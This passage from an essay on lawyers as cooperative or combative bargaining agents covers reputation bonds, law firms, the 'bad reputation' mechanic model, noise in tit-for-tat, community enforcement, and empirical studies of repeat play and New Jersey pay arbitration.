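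A client can also order its lawyer to defect. The professional rules in force in 1994 left the choice of lawful tactics largely to the client. One lawyer told Gilson and Mnookin that he had dealt with such an order by saying "en garde" to his opponent, as a warning not to rely on his usual openness. This protected his reputation, since the other side no longer expected cooperation, but it arguably broke his duty to keep his client's confidences.

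Withdrawing from the case would have been safer, if the rules allowed it. The American Bar Association's older code let a lawyer withdraw in this situation only if the client insisted on conduct that was illegal or broke a disciplinary rule, and its newer rules were ambiguous. Gilson and Mnookin propose that clients agree, when they hire a cooperative lawyer, that she may withdraw if she later disagrees with their tactics. An honest client gives up little by agreeing to this, and the agreement makes it easier for the other side to believe that the client means to cooperate.

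### The approach of retirement

A lawyer's bond shrinks as she gets closer to retirement. When *d* has fallen to 0.5, she expects only one more case, and her bond in the earlier example has dropped from $36,000 to $4,000. In her last case it is zero. Lawyers also tend to get their largest cases, and so be offered the largest bribes, late in their careers, after they have built up skill and reputation.

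If clients know which case will be a representative's last, they won't pay extra for her cooperation in it, because she will have no reason to cooperate. She then has no premium to lose in the case before, and the premium can unravel in this way back through her career, like cooperation in a game with a known last round.

Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this matters much in practice. They argue, following the economist Robert Frank, that someone who has cooperated all her life comes to see herself as a cooperative person and won't easily give that up. This is plausible, but they have no data on how retiring lawyers behave. They also mention a case in which the problem seems to have been real. The economic historian Avner Greif found that the Maghribi traders, a group of medieval merchants, held an agent's sons responsible for their father's dealings if the sons followed him into the business.

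A lawyer could avoid the problem by selling her practice when she retires. Cheating in her last case would lower the price, so she would still have something to lose. But a buyer can't easily take over a personal reputation, because opponents trusted the lawyer who has left.

### Betrayal that stays hidden

The contractor's lawyer may think she can leave out the engineer's email without getting caught. If the kitchen dispute were over $100,000, the contractor would pay her up to $20,000 to leave it out. With $45,000 in future premiums at stake, she refuses if the chance of exposure is above 44%. That chance depends on whether the other side's lawyer notices that something is missing and tells others.

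The formula also assumes that a single exposed betrayal destroys the whole premium. This is unlikely if other lawyers can't be sure whether they saw cheating or an honest mistake, because they will tend to give someone with a long clean record the benefit of the doubt. In the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) explains how this can undermine good conduct in a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. Customers pay more to a firm they think is competent, but even a competent firm that works hard sometimes delivers poor quality. After a long run of good results, one bad result barely hurts the firm's reputation, so it can safely stop trying. Customers foresee this, which removes the reward for building the reputation.

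In that model, the firm can keep making an effort if there is always some chance that it has changed from competent to inept, or back, without customers knowing. Customers then never become certain whether it is competent, so each bad result still hurts the firm. A cooperative lawyer's bond may similarly be strongest when her opponents trust her but keep checking.

### Law firms as holders of reputation

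A law firm can put a bigger bond behind each lawyer's promise than a lawyer working alone can. Suppose ten lawyers share a name, each earns a $5,000 premium per case, and a known betrayal by one costs all ten their premiums. At an 80% chance of exposure, the firm's bond is $360,000, compared with $36,000 for a lawyer working alone. At a 20% chance, the firm's bond is still $90,000, so the larger penalty can make up for betrayals being hard to detect.

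But if the ten share losses equally, the lawyer who cheats bears only $36,000 of that $360,000, which is no more than she would lose alone. The larger bond deters her only if her colleagues watch her and can punish her. They have good reason to watch, since they would bear the other $324,000, and they can see files that an opponent never will.

A firm can also outlive its members. Gilson and Mnookin, drawing on Kreps, suggest that young lawyers in effect buy into the firm's name by accepting lower pay early on, and that older lawyers sell their share before they retire. This gives the lawyers who stay a reason to protect the name, although a partner who has already sold her share may have little reason to.

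Selling the reputation on leaving would solve that. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) models a market in firm names and finds that it gives old and young owners equally strong incentives. But a good name doesn't reliably identify a good owner, because more able buyers cannot outbid less able ones. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, as Wolitzky summarises it, competent newcomers buy middling names and improve them, while some inept ones buy excellent names and deplete them. A client who hires a trusted firm after a change of owners could therefore be paying for a reputation that the new owners intend to use up.

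Many firms weaken their bond by the way they pay their lawyers. If a partner's pay depends on what she bills, losing a client can hurt her far more than it hurts the firm. In a firm of 100 partners who bill equal amounts, a client that supplies 0.5% of the revenue supplies half of one partner's billings, and that partner makes the decisions in the client's case. Associates may also want to prolong a dispute if promotion to partner depends on the hours they bill.

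Large clients also weaken the bond when they follow the slogan that they "hire lawyers, not law firms" to keep firms competing for their work. If clients and opponents look only at the individual lawyer's reputation, her betrayal no longer endangers her colleagues' premiums, and the bond falls from $360,000 back to $36,000.

Gilson and Mnookin found that the leading commercial firms of the time had no distinct reputations for cooperation. They suggest a boutique firm that accepts only cooperative work, and so would lose its business if it became known for fighting. If an opponent defected in the middle of a case, the boutique would bring in a separate litigator. The boutique would earn nothing from the fight, so other lawyers would have more reason to believe that the opponent had started it. A large firm could instead set up a cooperative department and pass such cases to its own litigators.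 That would be cheaper for the client, but the department would probably earn less than the rest of the firm, and the more profitable partners might resent sharing profits with it, or leave.

### Reputations for fighting

Some lawyers earn their living from a reputation for being difficult. In 1992 and 1993, Mnookin and an assistant interviewed divorce lawyers in California, including five members of an elite specialist association in the north of the state. The five knew each other's styles and agreed on which lawyers were combative. One cooperative lawyer said that a case against a certain "Attorney F" always meant going to court and "big bucks". Several cooperative lawyers said they turned away clients who wanted a fight, and that such clients usually went straight to a lawyer known to be combative. Gilson and Mnookin regard this small, informal survey as only suggestive.

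Real clients may have reasons to hire a gladiator, even though nobody gains by doing so in the pre-litigation game. Some divorcing spouses want to hurt each other, and some can afford a long fight when the other side can't. Robert Aronson, who drafted the association's standards of conduct, acknowledged that aggressive tactics sometimes win by intimidating or exhausting the opponent, though he thought they more often just caused delay and expense.

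The bond formula applies to fighters as well. A lawyer who earns a $5,000 premium for toughness, with the same career prospects and chance of exposure as before, risks $36,000 if people learn that she gave in early, so she has a reason to reject a settlement that would be good for her client. The interviews don't show whether lawyers do this, but it follows from the same reasoning that explains why a cooperator can be trusted. A client who hires a fighter as a bluff may find it hard to get her to settle.

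### When honest experts fear looking bad

Reputation can also do harm when the expert is honest and wants to help. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an expert whose concern for his reputation destroys all the value of his services. Motorists come to a mechanic one at a time, and each decides whether to hire him. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see what repairs he made but not whether they were the right ones. An honest mechanic wants the same thing as the motorist, while a dishonest one replaces every engine.

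Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one −2, and staying away 0. At first there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest. After eight replacements in a row, the chance is about 72%, and nobody will hire him again.

Suppose the mechanic is honest, has replaced seven engines in a row, and finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up instead, he harms this customer but proves that he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does tune-ups. He does the tune-up if he cares enough about future customers. With these numbers, valuing the next customer at least 75% as much as the present one is enough.

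The eighth motorist can work this out. She expects a tune-up whatever her car needs. That will be wrong half the time and she would lose 0.5 on average, so she stays away. Seven replacements in a row are therefore already enough to end the mechanic's business, and he faces the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first motorist, so nobody ever hires him, even though he was 99% likely to be honest.

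This version follows Wolitzky, who first assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved his honesty. Without that assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

A cooperative lawyer can face a similar choice when her opponent demands too many documents. She ought to object, but gladiators object to everything, and after several fair objections she may worry about being mistaken for one. If she protects her reputation by giving in to an unfair demand, she harms her client. A client who expects this has less reason to hire a cooperator.

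Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out which assumptions the result needs. Customers must be able to stay away, and nobody can learn anything new about the expert when they do. Each customer must care only about their own transaction. Everything the expert could do to attract customers must carry some risk of making the expert look dishonest, and some harmful act must carry less of that risk.

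Litigation meets these conditions only in part. Clients usually need some lawyer, but they can avoid a particular cooperator by hiring a gladiator. Most individuals sue once and care only about their own case. Fair objections can certainly look like obstruction. An opposing lawyer sees more of a case than the next motorist sees of a repair, but that may not be enough to prevent the effect. Ely and colleagues found that in the mechanic's case it persists even when later customers learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate.

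The main difference is who judges the expert. A lawyer's reputation depends heavily on opposing lawyers, who expect to meet her again and would also lose if cooperation collapsed. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-term interests. The market for cooperative lawyers therefore seems unlikely to break down completely, but a lawyer could quite plausibly concede too much at times to protect her reputation.

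The result also disappears if enough experts would do the right thing even when it hurt them. In the example above, motorists will hire the mechanic if there is more than a one-third chance that he is this kind of person. Frank's point about lawyers who see themselves as cooperative therefore matters here as well as at retirement. But a few such experts might not help much, because when both the unconditionally honest and the dishonest are rare, the honest have to be many times more common than the dishonest.

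Shortening motorists' memories does not easily solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, an article in *Economic Inquiry*, examines what happens if motorists see only the mechanic's recent repairs. A long memory still ruins the market. A short one prevents the harm, but only because motorists learn too little to change their choices. No length in between gives them useful information without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

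It helps more if an honest expert can do something visible that a dishonest one would not. In one variant by Ely and colleagues, the mechanic can give customers money as well as repair their cars. If the gift is large enough to attract customers by itself, an honest mechanic can show that he is honest by giving it at the start, and customers keep coming. The boutique law firm makes a similar sacrifice when it passes a profitable dispute to someone else, and other lawyers can see this without judging whether any particular objection was fair.

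## Repeated dealings between lawyers, and how they judge each other's conduct

A lawyer's reputation is worth protecting only if other lawyers notice when she cheats and treat her differently afterwards. This is easiest when the same two lawyers oppose each other repeatedly, since each can judge the other from experience. If Gilson and Mnookin are right, such pairs should fight less than strangers.

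### Lawyers who keep meeting in court

*Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (Johnston and Waldfogel, 2002) combines records of roughly 2,000 civil cases, filed in 1994 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which includes Philadelphia, with the names of the lawyers and their firms. Some litigants filed many cases, but very few pairs of litigants faced each other often. Lawyers did face each other often, and cases between lawyers who met repeatedly in these records ended sooner and were more likely to settle.

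Two lawyers who had opposed each other for years in state court, but only once in this sample, would be counted as strangers. Such errors usually make two groups seem more alike than they are, so the real difference may be larger than the measured one.

Johnston and Waldfogel also accounted for each lawyer's own speed. A lawyer who closes cases quickly can take on more of them, so she meets the same opponents more often, and her cases are short whoever is on the other side. Without the adjustment, repeated dealings could appear to shorten cases when the lawyer's own speed was the cause. With it, they could test whether two lawyers who meet often finish faster against each other than their usual pace would predict.

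A lawyer's average speed can still hide differences among her own cases. Suppose she mostly handles car accidents, where she meets the same few insurance lawyers, and occasionally takes a contract dispute against a stranger. Her accident cases may be quick because they are simple. Two lawyers may also oppose each other in a batch of suits over one product, which they can settle with a single bargain. Ruling out these explanations would require comparing repeat pairs with strangers in the same kind of case and counting each batch of related suits once.

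Another possibility is that clients who already want to settle choose lawyers who get on with the other side's lawyer. This is harder to classify, because the pre-litigation game also has clients choose lawyers this way. The theory would be wrong only if the same clients would have settled as quickly with lawyers who had never met. That is hard to test with court records, because nobody assigns lawyers to civil clients at random.

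Game theorists distinguish direct reciprocity, cooperating with those who have cooperated with you, from indirect reciprocity, cooperating with those known to have cooperated with others. If every lawyer in Philadelphia heard about every betrayal, a lawyer would lose as much future trust by cheating a stranger as by cheating an old opponent, and repeat pairs would have no special reason to behave well. Repeat pairs settled faster, which suggests that first-hand dealings encouraged cooperation in a way that gossip did not, although two lawyers who know each other's habits may also just find it easier to bargain. For a reputation bond to cover all of a lawyer's future cases, against any opponent, word of the lawyer's conduct must also reach lawyers who have never faced them.

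### Lawyers who used to be on the same side

Knowing the other side's lawyer can also make a case worse. *When Friends Become Foes* (Uribe, Sytch and Kim, 2019) covers 4,913 American patent, trademark and copyright lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2015, in which 21,757 lawyers represented 11,206 companies. In such cases, lawyers from different firms often work together for companies on the same side and later oppose each other for other clients. Professional rules bar a lawyer from opposing a former client in many situations, but they allow her to oppose a former ally.

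Uribe and colleagues found that cases generally ended sooner when the opposing lawyers had once been allies. But when the two companies had sued each other before or were close competitors, old ties between the lawyers were associated with longer cases and a greater chance of trial. The researchers estimated that if nearly all the opposing lawyers were former allies, the chance of trial would fall from 19% to about 5% between companies with no history of litigation, but rise to about 27% between companies that had sued each other before.

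They attribute this to clients' fear of disloyalty. A company suing an old enemy may worry that its lawyer will go easy on a friend, and the lawyer can calm that fear by being visibly unhelpful to the other side. One in-house lawyer told them that outside counsel do not advertise their relationships with the other side when competing for work.

To measure unhelpfulness, Uribe and colleagues counted how many entries in each court file recorded an agreement between the lawyers, such as extra time to file a brief or permission to correct a mistaken filing. Their estimates imply that if all the opposing lawyers were former allies, the share of such entries would be about nine percentage points higher between companies with no past lawsuits, and about five points lower between companies that had sued each other. Lawyers have wide discretion over these agreements, so a change in attitude could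 plausibly show up there. But the drop in these agreements accounts for only 16% of the added risk of trial between companies that had sued each other, and 4% of the added delay. The rest may come from other hostile conduct or from something unrelated to the lawyers' attitudes.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. All the opposing lawyers were former allies in only 34 cases, so few cases directly support the estimates of 5% and 27%. When a fifth of the lawyer pairs had worked together, the estimated chance of trial was 14% between companies with no past lawsuits and 18% between old enemies. Before statistical adjustment, 26% of cases between hostile or competing companies went to trial when some of the lawyers had been allies, and 23% when none had. With 770 cases in one group and 1,251 in the other, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

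The estimates for delay deserve even more caution. Uribe and colleagues estimate that cases between old enemies lasted about 30 months longer when the lawyers were all former allies. However, they report a mean of 7.52 and a standard deviation of 4.60 for the logarithm of case length in days, which would put a case one standard deviation above the mean at about 500 years. At least one of those figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

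They checked whether clients' choices could explain the pattern. Defendants showed no tendency to pick lawyers with ties to the plaintiff's lawyers, and the results held among junior lawyers, whom firms usually assign without asking the client. The unhelpful behaviour was much more common when the lawyers were still working together on another case, while finished collaborations had no significant effect. This fits the loyalty explanation well, because a client has most reason to worry when its lawyer still earns money from working with the opposing lawyer.

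The sociologist Erving Goffman described American lawyers waiting for a recess before being friendly with each other, so that their clients wouldn't see. Uribe and colleagues found that hostility in court seems to cost clients a good deal, which suggests it is more than a performance. When a case ended between companies that had fought before, and the lawyers had old ties, the companies' market value fell by an average of more than $120 million relative to the value predicted from the wider market. They found no significant loss for companies that were merely competitors.

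### How both findings can be true

The Philadelphia lawyers had previously met as opponents, while the intellectual property lawyers had been allies. The fact that a lawyer fought the same opponent last year gives her client little reason to doubt her loyalty. Uribe and colleagues also recorded how many of the opposing lawyers had previously faced each other, so their data come closest to a later test of the Philadelphia result.

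If all the opposing lawyers had met before, the odds of a trial were about half as high, which would lower the average 22% chance of trial to about 13%. This agrees with Johnston and Waldfogel on settlement but not on speed, since these cases were if anything slightly longer, though the evidence for that is weak. The companies' share prices also did 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points worse when the case ended, so avoiding a trial doesn't necessarily mean the case went well for the client.

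Uribe and colleagues included this measure to adjust their main comparison, not to test it. Lawyers who had met before often represented companies that had also met before, so the two influences are hard to separate.

The clients differed as well. Hardly any pairs of litigants in Philadelphia faced each other often, so few can have held grudges from earlier cases. Even among the intellectual property cases, 3,866 of the 4,913 involved no companies that had previously sued each other, and in such cases old ties between lawyers seemed to help. Familiarity seems to make it easier for lawyers to cooperate, but they use that familiarity only when their clients will tolerate it.

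Gilson and Mnookin's lawyer therefore has two reputations to protect. Opposing lawyers judge whether she deals openly, and clients judge whether she is on their side. The same conduct usually serves both. But in a case between old enemies, agreeing to move a hearing may strengthen her reputation with opposing lawyers and damage it with clients, who pay her.

### What lawyers say about one another

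Gilson and Mnookin also relied on Mnookin's conversations with California divorce lawyers, because court records do not show what lawyers think of each other. He talked to 20 of them at a week-long retreat in 1992, then held longer interviews with five members of the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, a specialist association. Three of the five had reputations as cooperators and two as fighters. Each of the five described their own style and that of nine other members.

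The lawyers agreed about who was combative. One whom others called exhausting to face described himself in similar but kinder terms, saying he liked to try cases and think up new legal arguments for a judge to decide. The cooperators said that more than half their income came from cases against other Academy members. In those cases they usually exchanged documents informally and seldom used depositions or written questions, unless the opponent was a known fighter. A former president of the Academy, who described himself as willing to cooperate or fight, said that as a sixtieth birthday present to himself he had decided never again to take a case against a certain Los Angeles firm.

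People with different styles and interests gave similar accounts, which is decent evidence that such lawyers have reputations but much weaker evidence that the reputations cause cooperation. Nobody checked what the lawyers said against their files, or asked how the same lawyers behaved towards equally skilled strangers. The wealthy couples who hire Academy members may also have cases that are easier or harder to settle than those of other couples.

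In Wayne Brazil's 1980 study of Chicago litigators, which Gilson and Mnookin cite, "regulars" were experienced lawyers who practised in the same few fields in the same city, met more than occasionally, and knew each other or each other's firms. Regulars reported less evasion and harassment over documents when they opposed each other than when one of them faced an inexperienced or unfamiliar lawyer. Brazil thought they behaved like small-town lawyers. They felt social pressure from their peers, and each knew that the other would have chances to retaliate.

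But Brazil's definition also required that regulars' styles be similar, or "well known and essentially accepted by one another". Lawyers who can't stand each other's methods are therefore less likely to count as regulars, so the definition partly selects for good behaviour. Experience could also explain the good behaviour, because two specialists know which documents matter and so have less reason to ask for everything or to suspect a refusal.

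### How one misunderstanding spreads

Most litigators, according to Gilson and Mnookin, say they are neither cooperators nor gladiators. They say they cooperate until the other side defects and then hit back, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. If nearly everyone does this, it is puzzling that anyone defects first. Some lawyers may be flattering themselves. But two who are telling the truth can also end up fighting, because lawyers can misjudge whether the other side cooperated or defected. Game theorists call such errors noise.

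Suppose two lawyers, Carr and Dunn, meet repeatedly in disputes with the payoffs of the litigation game, and both play tit-for-tat. In the second dispute, Carr makes a fair objection to one of Dunn's requests, but Dunn mistakes it for an attempt to hide something.

| Dispute | Carr | Dunn | Payoff to Carr's client | Payoff to Dunn's client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discloses | Discloses | $50 | $50 |
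| 2 | Discloses, but Dunn thinks Carr hid something | Discloses | $50 | $50 |
| 3 | Discloses | Hides, in retaliation for dispute 2 | $15 | $70 |
| 4 | Hides, in retaliation for dispute 3 | Discloses | $70 | $15 |
| 5 | Discloses | Hides, in retaliation for dispute 4 | $15 | $70 |

From the third dispute on, each lawyer punishes the other for the last punishment. Their clients average $42.50 a dispute instead of $50. Both lawyers can truthfully say they never defected without a reason, and each will think the other started it.

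Only another mistake can end the cycle. Both lawyers go back to disclosing if Dunn overlooks one of Carr's real defections, but both start hiding in every dispute if Dunn mistakes another honest disclosure for a defection. When such errors occur at random, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time in the long run, and Gilson and Mnookin point out that this holds however rare the errors are. Rarer errors start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer before another error ends it.

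It can take many disputes to reach the long run, though. If each lawyer misreads the other 1% of the time, the first error comes after about 50 disputes on average, and they have a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 disputes without one. If each misreads the other 10% of the time, the first error comes after about five disputes on average, and the chance of getting through 20 without one is under 2%. Reducing errors is therefore well worthwhile for lawyers who meet a limited number of times.

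A more forgiving strategy also helps. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament like the ones tit-for-tat had won for Axelrod, but added noise. Tit-for-tat came eighth of 13, which showed that its earlier wins had depended on players seeing each other's moves perfectly. The winner was more forgiving, and the strategies that did well were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. A generous player can wait to see whether bad conduct continues, since several defections in a row are unlikely to be one misunderstanding. The same strategy might not do best among lawyers, though, because the ranking in any such tournament depends on which strategies enter it.

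The litigation game gives a rough idea of how much a lawyer can forgive. Suppose Carr and Dunn each forgive a third of the other's apparent defections, chosen at random. A misreading then leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. But if Carr forgives too often, Dunn can exploit it. Hiding once gains Dunn's current client $20 and costs the next one $35 if Carr retaliates. If the lawyers are sure to meet again, hiding doesn't pay as long as Carr forgives less than 3/7 of the time (about 43%). If the chance of another meeting is 90%, the limit is just over 36%.

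### Restraint within a single lawsuit

Gilson and Mnookin doubted that the many exchanges within one lawsuit could produce cooperation, partly because of noise. An experiment in the working paper *Repeated Interaction, Deep Pockets, and Litigation Spending* gives some reason to think they were too pessimistic. Eastman and Viswanath (2003) had 118 business students at Rutgers University litigate an imaginary car accident worth $100,000, each against another student. A student's chance of winning equalled their share of the total effective spending, and the students knew that some ways of spending would turn out to be more effective than others.

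If every dollar is equally effective, two students who care only about money should each spend $25,000. At that point, one more dollar raises the chance of winning by 1 in 100,000, which is worth a dollar. Students who chose all their spending at once, without seeing what the other did, spent $30,140 on average. Those who took turns, seeing each move before making the next, spent $11,140.

The students who took turns had no history with each other and no later case together. Nobody told them what counted as high or low spending, so it wasn't obvious when an opponent had defected. They also did not play tit-for-tat. Only one of the 31 pairs spent equal amounts, and defendants rarely matched what the plaintiff had just spent. Restraint in a lawsuit may therefore be less fragile than the feud between Carr and Dunn suggests.

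The result warrants caution, partly because no real money was at stake. The students who took turns were in law classes and the others in finance classes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The restraint also depended on the opponent. Among those taking turns, average spending was $5,350 when the defendant was an individual driver and $15,920 when it was the driver's employer, a pizza company.

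### Why large professions and complicated cases weaken reputations

Lawyers can correct for noise if they deal with each other often enough, because a single misreading matters less after ten good experiences. Any two lawyers meet less often in a larger community. A litigator with 20 cases a year, each against a randomly chosen colleague, will meet any particular colleague about once every two years in a community of 41 lawyers and about once a century in a community of 2,001.

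The cases also have to be clear enough to learn from. Suppose a cooperator seems obstructive in 20% of cases and a gladiator in 80%. A lawyer who starts with no idea which type she is facing can be about 98% sure that her opponent is a cooperator after three cases in which he seemed cooperative. If the cases are so complicated that the figures are 40% and 60%, she needs about ten such cases in a row, and even a true cooperator would rarely seem cooperative ten times in a row. In the community of 41 lawyers, she would need about six years to judge an opponent if the cases were clear, and at least 20 if they were this complicated.

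American commercial law moved in the wrong direction on both counts. Only 38 law firms had more than 50 lawyers in the late 1950s, but 508 did by 1985. The largest firm in 1968 had 169 lawyers, and by 1993, 184 firms were bigger than that. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that older litigators had earned their reputations when the leading lawyers in a city dealt with each other daily. Younger litigators didn't have that chance, and a lawyer who can't become known as a cooperator may as well be combative. As the older generation retired, litigation would have become more hostile even if nobody's character had changed.

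Large firms also handle more kinds of dispute. When a client gains from delay, as debtors did when market interest rates were high, a lawyer serves the client by fighting. An opponent who wrongly thinks both sides could gain from cooperation will see this as a betrayal, so a lawyer can lose a good reputation without ever having cheated in a case where cooperation made sense. Hiring a known cooperator reduces the confusion a little, because the other side can infer that the client, or at least the lawyer, sees something to gain from cooperating.

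The evidence on community size is thin. Family lawyers told Gilson and Mnookin that divorce practice was more hostile in New York and Los Angeles than in San Francisco, which fits the argument. English barristers, who are few and work close together in London's inns of court, have a reputation for fighting less than American lawyers, but English procedure differs in many other ways. But the California lawyers also described some communities as much more hostile than far larger ones. Gilson and Mnookin attribute this to legal culture. Where everyone expects a fight, a newcomer does best to prepare for one, so a town that has become hostile can stay that way.

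Specialisation, by contrast, makes repeated dealings more likely. A city may have thousands of lawyers but only a few dozen who regularly handle rich people's divorces, and those few dozen can know each other well.

### When lawyers rely on each other's reports

In a community too large for members to judge each other from personal experience, the punishment for cheating has to come from people the cheater never harmed. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) worked out when this is possible among people who keep changing partners.

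Cooperation can last even if each person knows only what has happened to them. Suppose everyone follows the rule that anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everybody. If Carr cheats Dunn, Dunn cheats the next opponent, who cheats the next, and the cheating spreads until it reaches Carr. Fear of starting this collapse can keep Carr honest.

The threat is far stronger in a small group. If everyone meets one randomly chosen opponent in each round, the number of cheats can at most double from one round to the next. In a group of ten, Carr's chance of facing a cheat is 1 in 9 in the first round after the betrayal and can be as high as 7 in 9 by the third. In a group of 1,000, it is below 1% in the third round and can't pass 50% before the ninth, so Carr has plenty of time to profit and may retire first.

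This kind of enforcement would also be dangerous among real lawyers, because a single misreading could set off the same collapse as a real betrayal. Someone who has been cheated must also be willing to start the collapse, though it will ruin her own future dealings too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes such contagion as a way to support cooperation in large groups where people know little about each other's past. In small groups, where members can see each other's conduct accurately, they can simply exclude or punish the person responsible.

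Kandori also showed that a large group can do better if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the group updates by a clear rule. Suppose every lawyer is in either good or bad standing. A lawyer in good standing cooperates with others in good standing, and loses that standing if she cheats one of them. She can defect against a lawyer in bad standing without losing her own good standing. Without that exception, anyone who punished a cheat would look like a cheat to the next opponent. With suitable labels, a community whose members care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that benefits all of them. The community can also stay stuck in a bad outcome, so the theory shows what a reputation system could achieve but doesn't predict that lawyers will achieve it.

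Professional associations can supply some of what the labels require. The Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers had more than 1,200 members in 22 chapters when Gilson and Mnookin wrote. Its meetings gave members more chances to observe each other and gossip. In 1992 the Academy also published standards of conduct, in which it told members to exchange documents cooperatively where possible and not to use demands for information to delay or harass. A shared definition reduces noise, because lawyers can compare an opponent's conduct with a written standard instead of with their own habits.

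Academy membership was a weak sign that a lawyer would cooperate. To join, a lawyer needed an invitation from two members, ten years in practice, at least three-quarters of it in family law, and a pass in a demanding examination. The Academy asked local judges and lawyers about each candidate's ethics, but it still admitted lawyers known to be combative. Los Angeles had an active chapter with the same standards, but its members fought more than those in San Francisco.

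Gilson and Mnookin imagine an association that would go further by admitting only lawyers whom existing members could vouch for as cooperators, and suspending or expelling those who defected. No such body existed in 1994. Deciding whom to expel would be difficult, because much of what lawyers do to each other is observable to the victim but hard to prove to a committee. The association would miss most betrayals if it required strong proof. But if it took members at their word, Carr could lose the trust of every lawyer who relied on the association's label, not just Dunn's, because of Dunn's honest mistake about Carr's objection, unless the association heard Carr's side first.

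## When hiring a representative is itself the prisoner's dilemma

In the lawsuits described so far, each side had a lawyer and chose only what kind. Where people may also speak for themselves, they must first decide whether to hire one. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl argue in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013) that this decision can itself be a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means not hiring a lawyer. Their paper extends the 1993 study by Ashenfelter and Bloom, to which Gilson and Mnookin had replied.

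### How two lawyers cancel each other out

In the model, a town and its police union cannot agree on next year's pay rise, so an arbitrator decides. Neither side knows exactly what rise the arbitrator will think fair. If only the union hires a lawyer, the expected rise goes up by *a*; if only the employer does, it goes down by *a*. Each lawyer costs *x*, and both *a* and *x* are percentages of the wage bill. If both sides hire lawyers, the effects cancel, but each side still pays *x*.

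| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | Employer 0, union 0 | Employer −*a*, union *a* − *x* |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | Employer *a* − *x*, union −*a* | Employer −*x*, union −*x* |

This is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *a* − *x* is positive. If the employer has no lawyer, the union gains *a* − *x* by hiring one. If the employer has a lawyer, the union loses *x* if it hires one and *a* if it doesn't. The same is true for the employer. Suppose *a* is 2% and *x* is 0.5%. If only one side hires a lawyer, it gains 1.5% and the other loses 2%, but if both do, each loses 0.5%.

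The lawyers don't have to be equally good for this to hold, but the gap between their effects has to be smaller than *x*. If it is larger, the side with the better lawyer does better than if neither side had hired one, even after paying her. The model also assumes that the parties disagree about a single number. In a dispute over several issues, lawyers might find trades that leave both sides better off.

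### Pay disputes in New Jersey

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey's default method for settling deadlocked pay disputes with police and firefighters was final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a rise, and the arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 cases in which they could tell who had a lawyer. Employers won 41% of the cases without lawyers and 45% of those with lawyers on both sides. They won 19% when only the union had a lawyer and 71% when only the employer did.

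Parties with lawyers might simply have made more reasonable offers. The researchers therefore adjusted for the average of the two offers and for the year in the 620 cases where they knew both offers. An employer's lawyer still raised the employer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points, and a union's lawyer lowered it by about 25. Assuming arbitrators chose whichever offer was closer to the pay rise they thought fair, a union's lawyer raised that figure by 2.12 percentage points and an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.48.

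A permanent 1% raise for one officer was worth a lump sum of perhaps $2,000 to $3,000. Unions paid about $5,000 a case in legal fees, and employers paid up to $15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues conclude that hiring a lawyer was worthwhile for either side once a force had five to ten officers.

That seems about right for unions but low for employers. By 1984 the two offers were about 1.5 points apart on average, so raising the chance of winning by 25 points was worth a little under 0.4 points of pay, or roughly $900 an officer. At that rate, a union of six officers would recover its fee, while an employer paying $15,000 would need a force of about 16. A lawyer is worth more than this if she also lets her client make a bolder offer without losing more often. Either way, hiring one was tempting for all but the smallest forces.

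It is harder to show that both sides ended up worse off. Only 61 cases had no lawyers, so the true difference behind the observed 41% and 45% could range from about 9 points in the unions' favour to 17 in the employers'. The fees were also small compared with the stakes. In a force of 100, a tenth of a percentage point of pay is worth about $25,000, so an employer would come out ahead after paying $15,000 if its lawyer was better by even that much. Both sides certainly spent money on lawyers, but we can't rule out from the records that one of them recovered its fee.

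### The drift towards lawyers on both sides

In 1978, both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases. The share averaged 44% over the first six years, 51% over the next six and 67% over the last six. Unions used lawyers much more often than employers at first, but by the end each side used one about 90% of the time.

In 495 of the 814 cases, the town and its union had been to arbitration before, so they had some of the repetition that can support cooperation. But employers used lawyers in 57% of their first cases and 68% of their fifth and later ones. Although the evidence for that increase is fairly weak, there is no sign that employers were learning to cooperate. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned slowly how dangerous it was to come without a lawyer, or may have gone without one at first in the hope that unions would do the same, and then given up.

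Lawyers may have helped when the arbitration system was new. Parties often end up in arbitration because each expects too much from it, and a lawyer can correct a client's expectations. Between 1978 and 1983, the two final offers were 0.59 percentage points closer when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests that lawyers persuaded employers to offer more. After 1983 the effect was close to zero, and union lawyers had no clear effect in any period. The early effect is one barely significant result out of six, so it could be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible because nobody yet knew what arbitrators would accept.

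The study is also limited to disputes that reached an arbitrator, so it leaves out any in which a sensible lawyer succeeded in persuading her client to settle beforehand.

### Three other kinds of dispute

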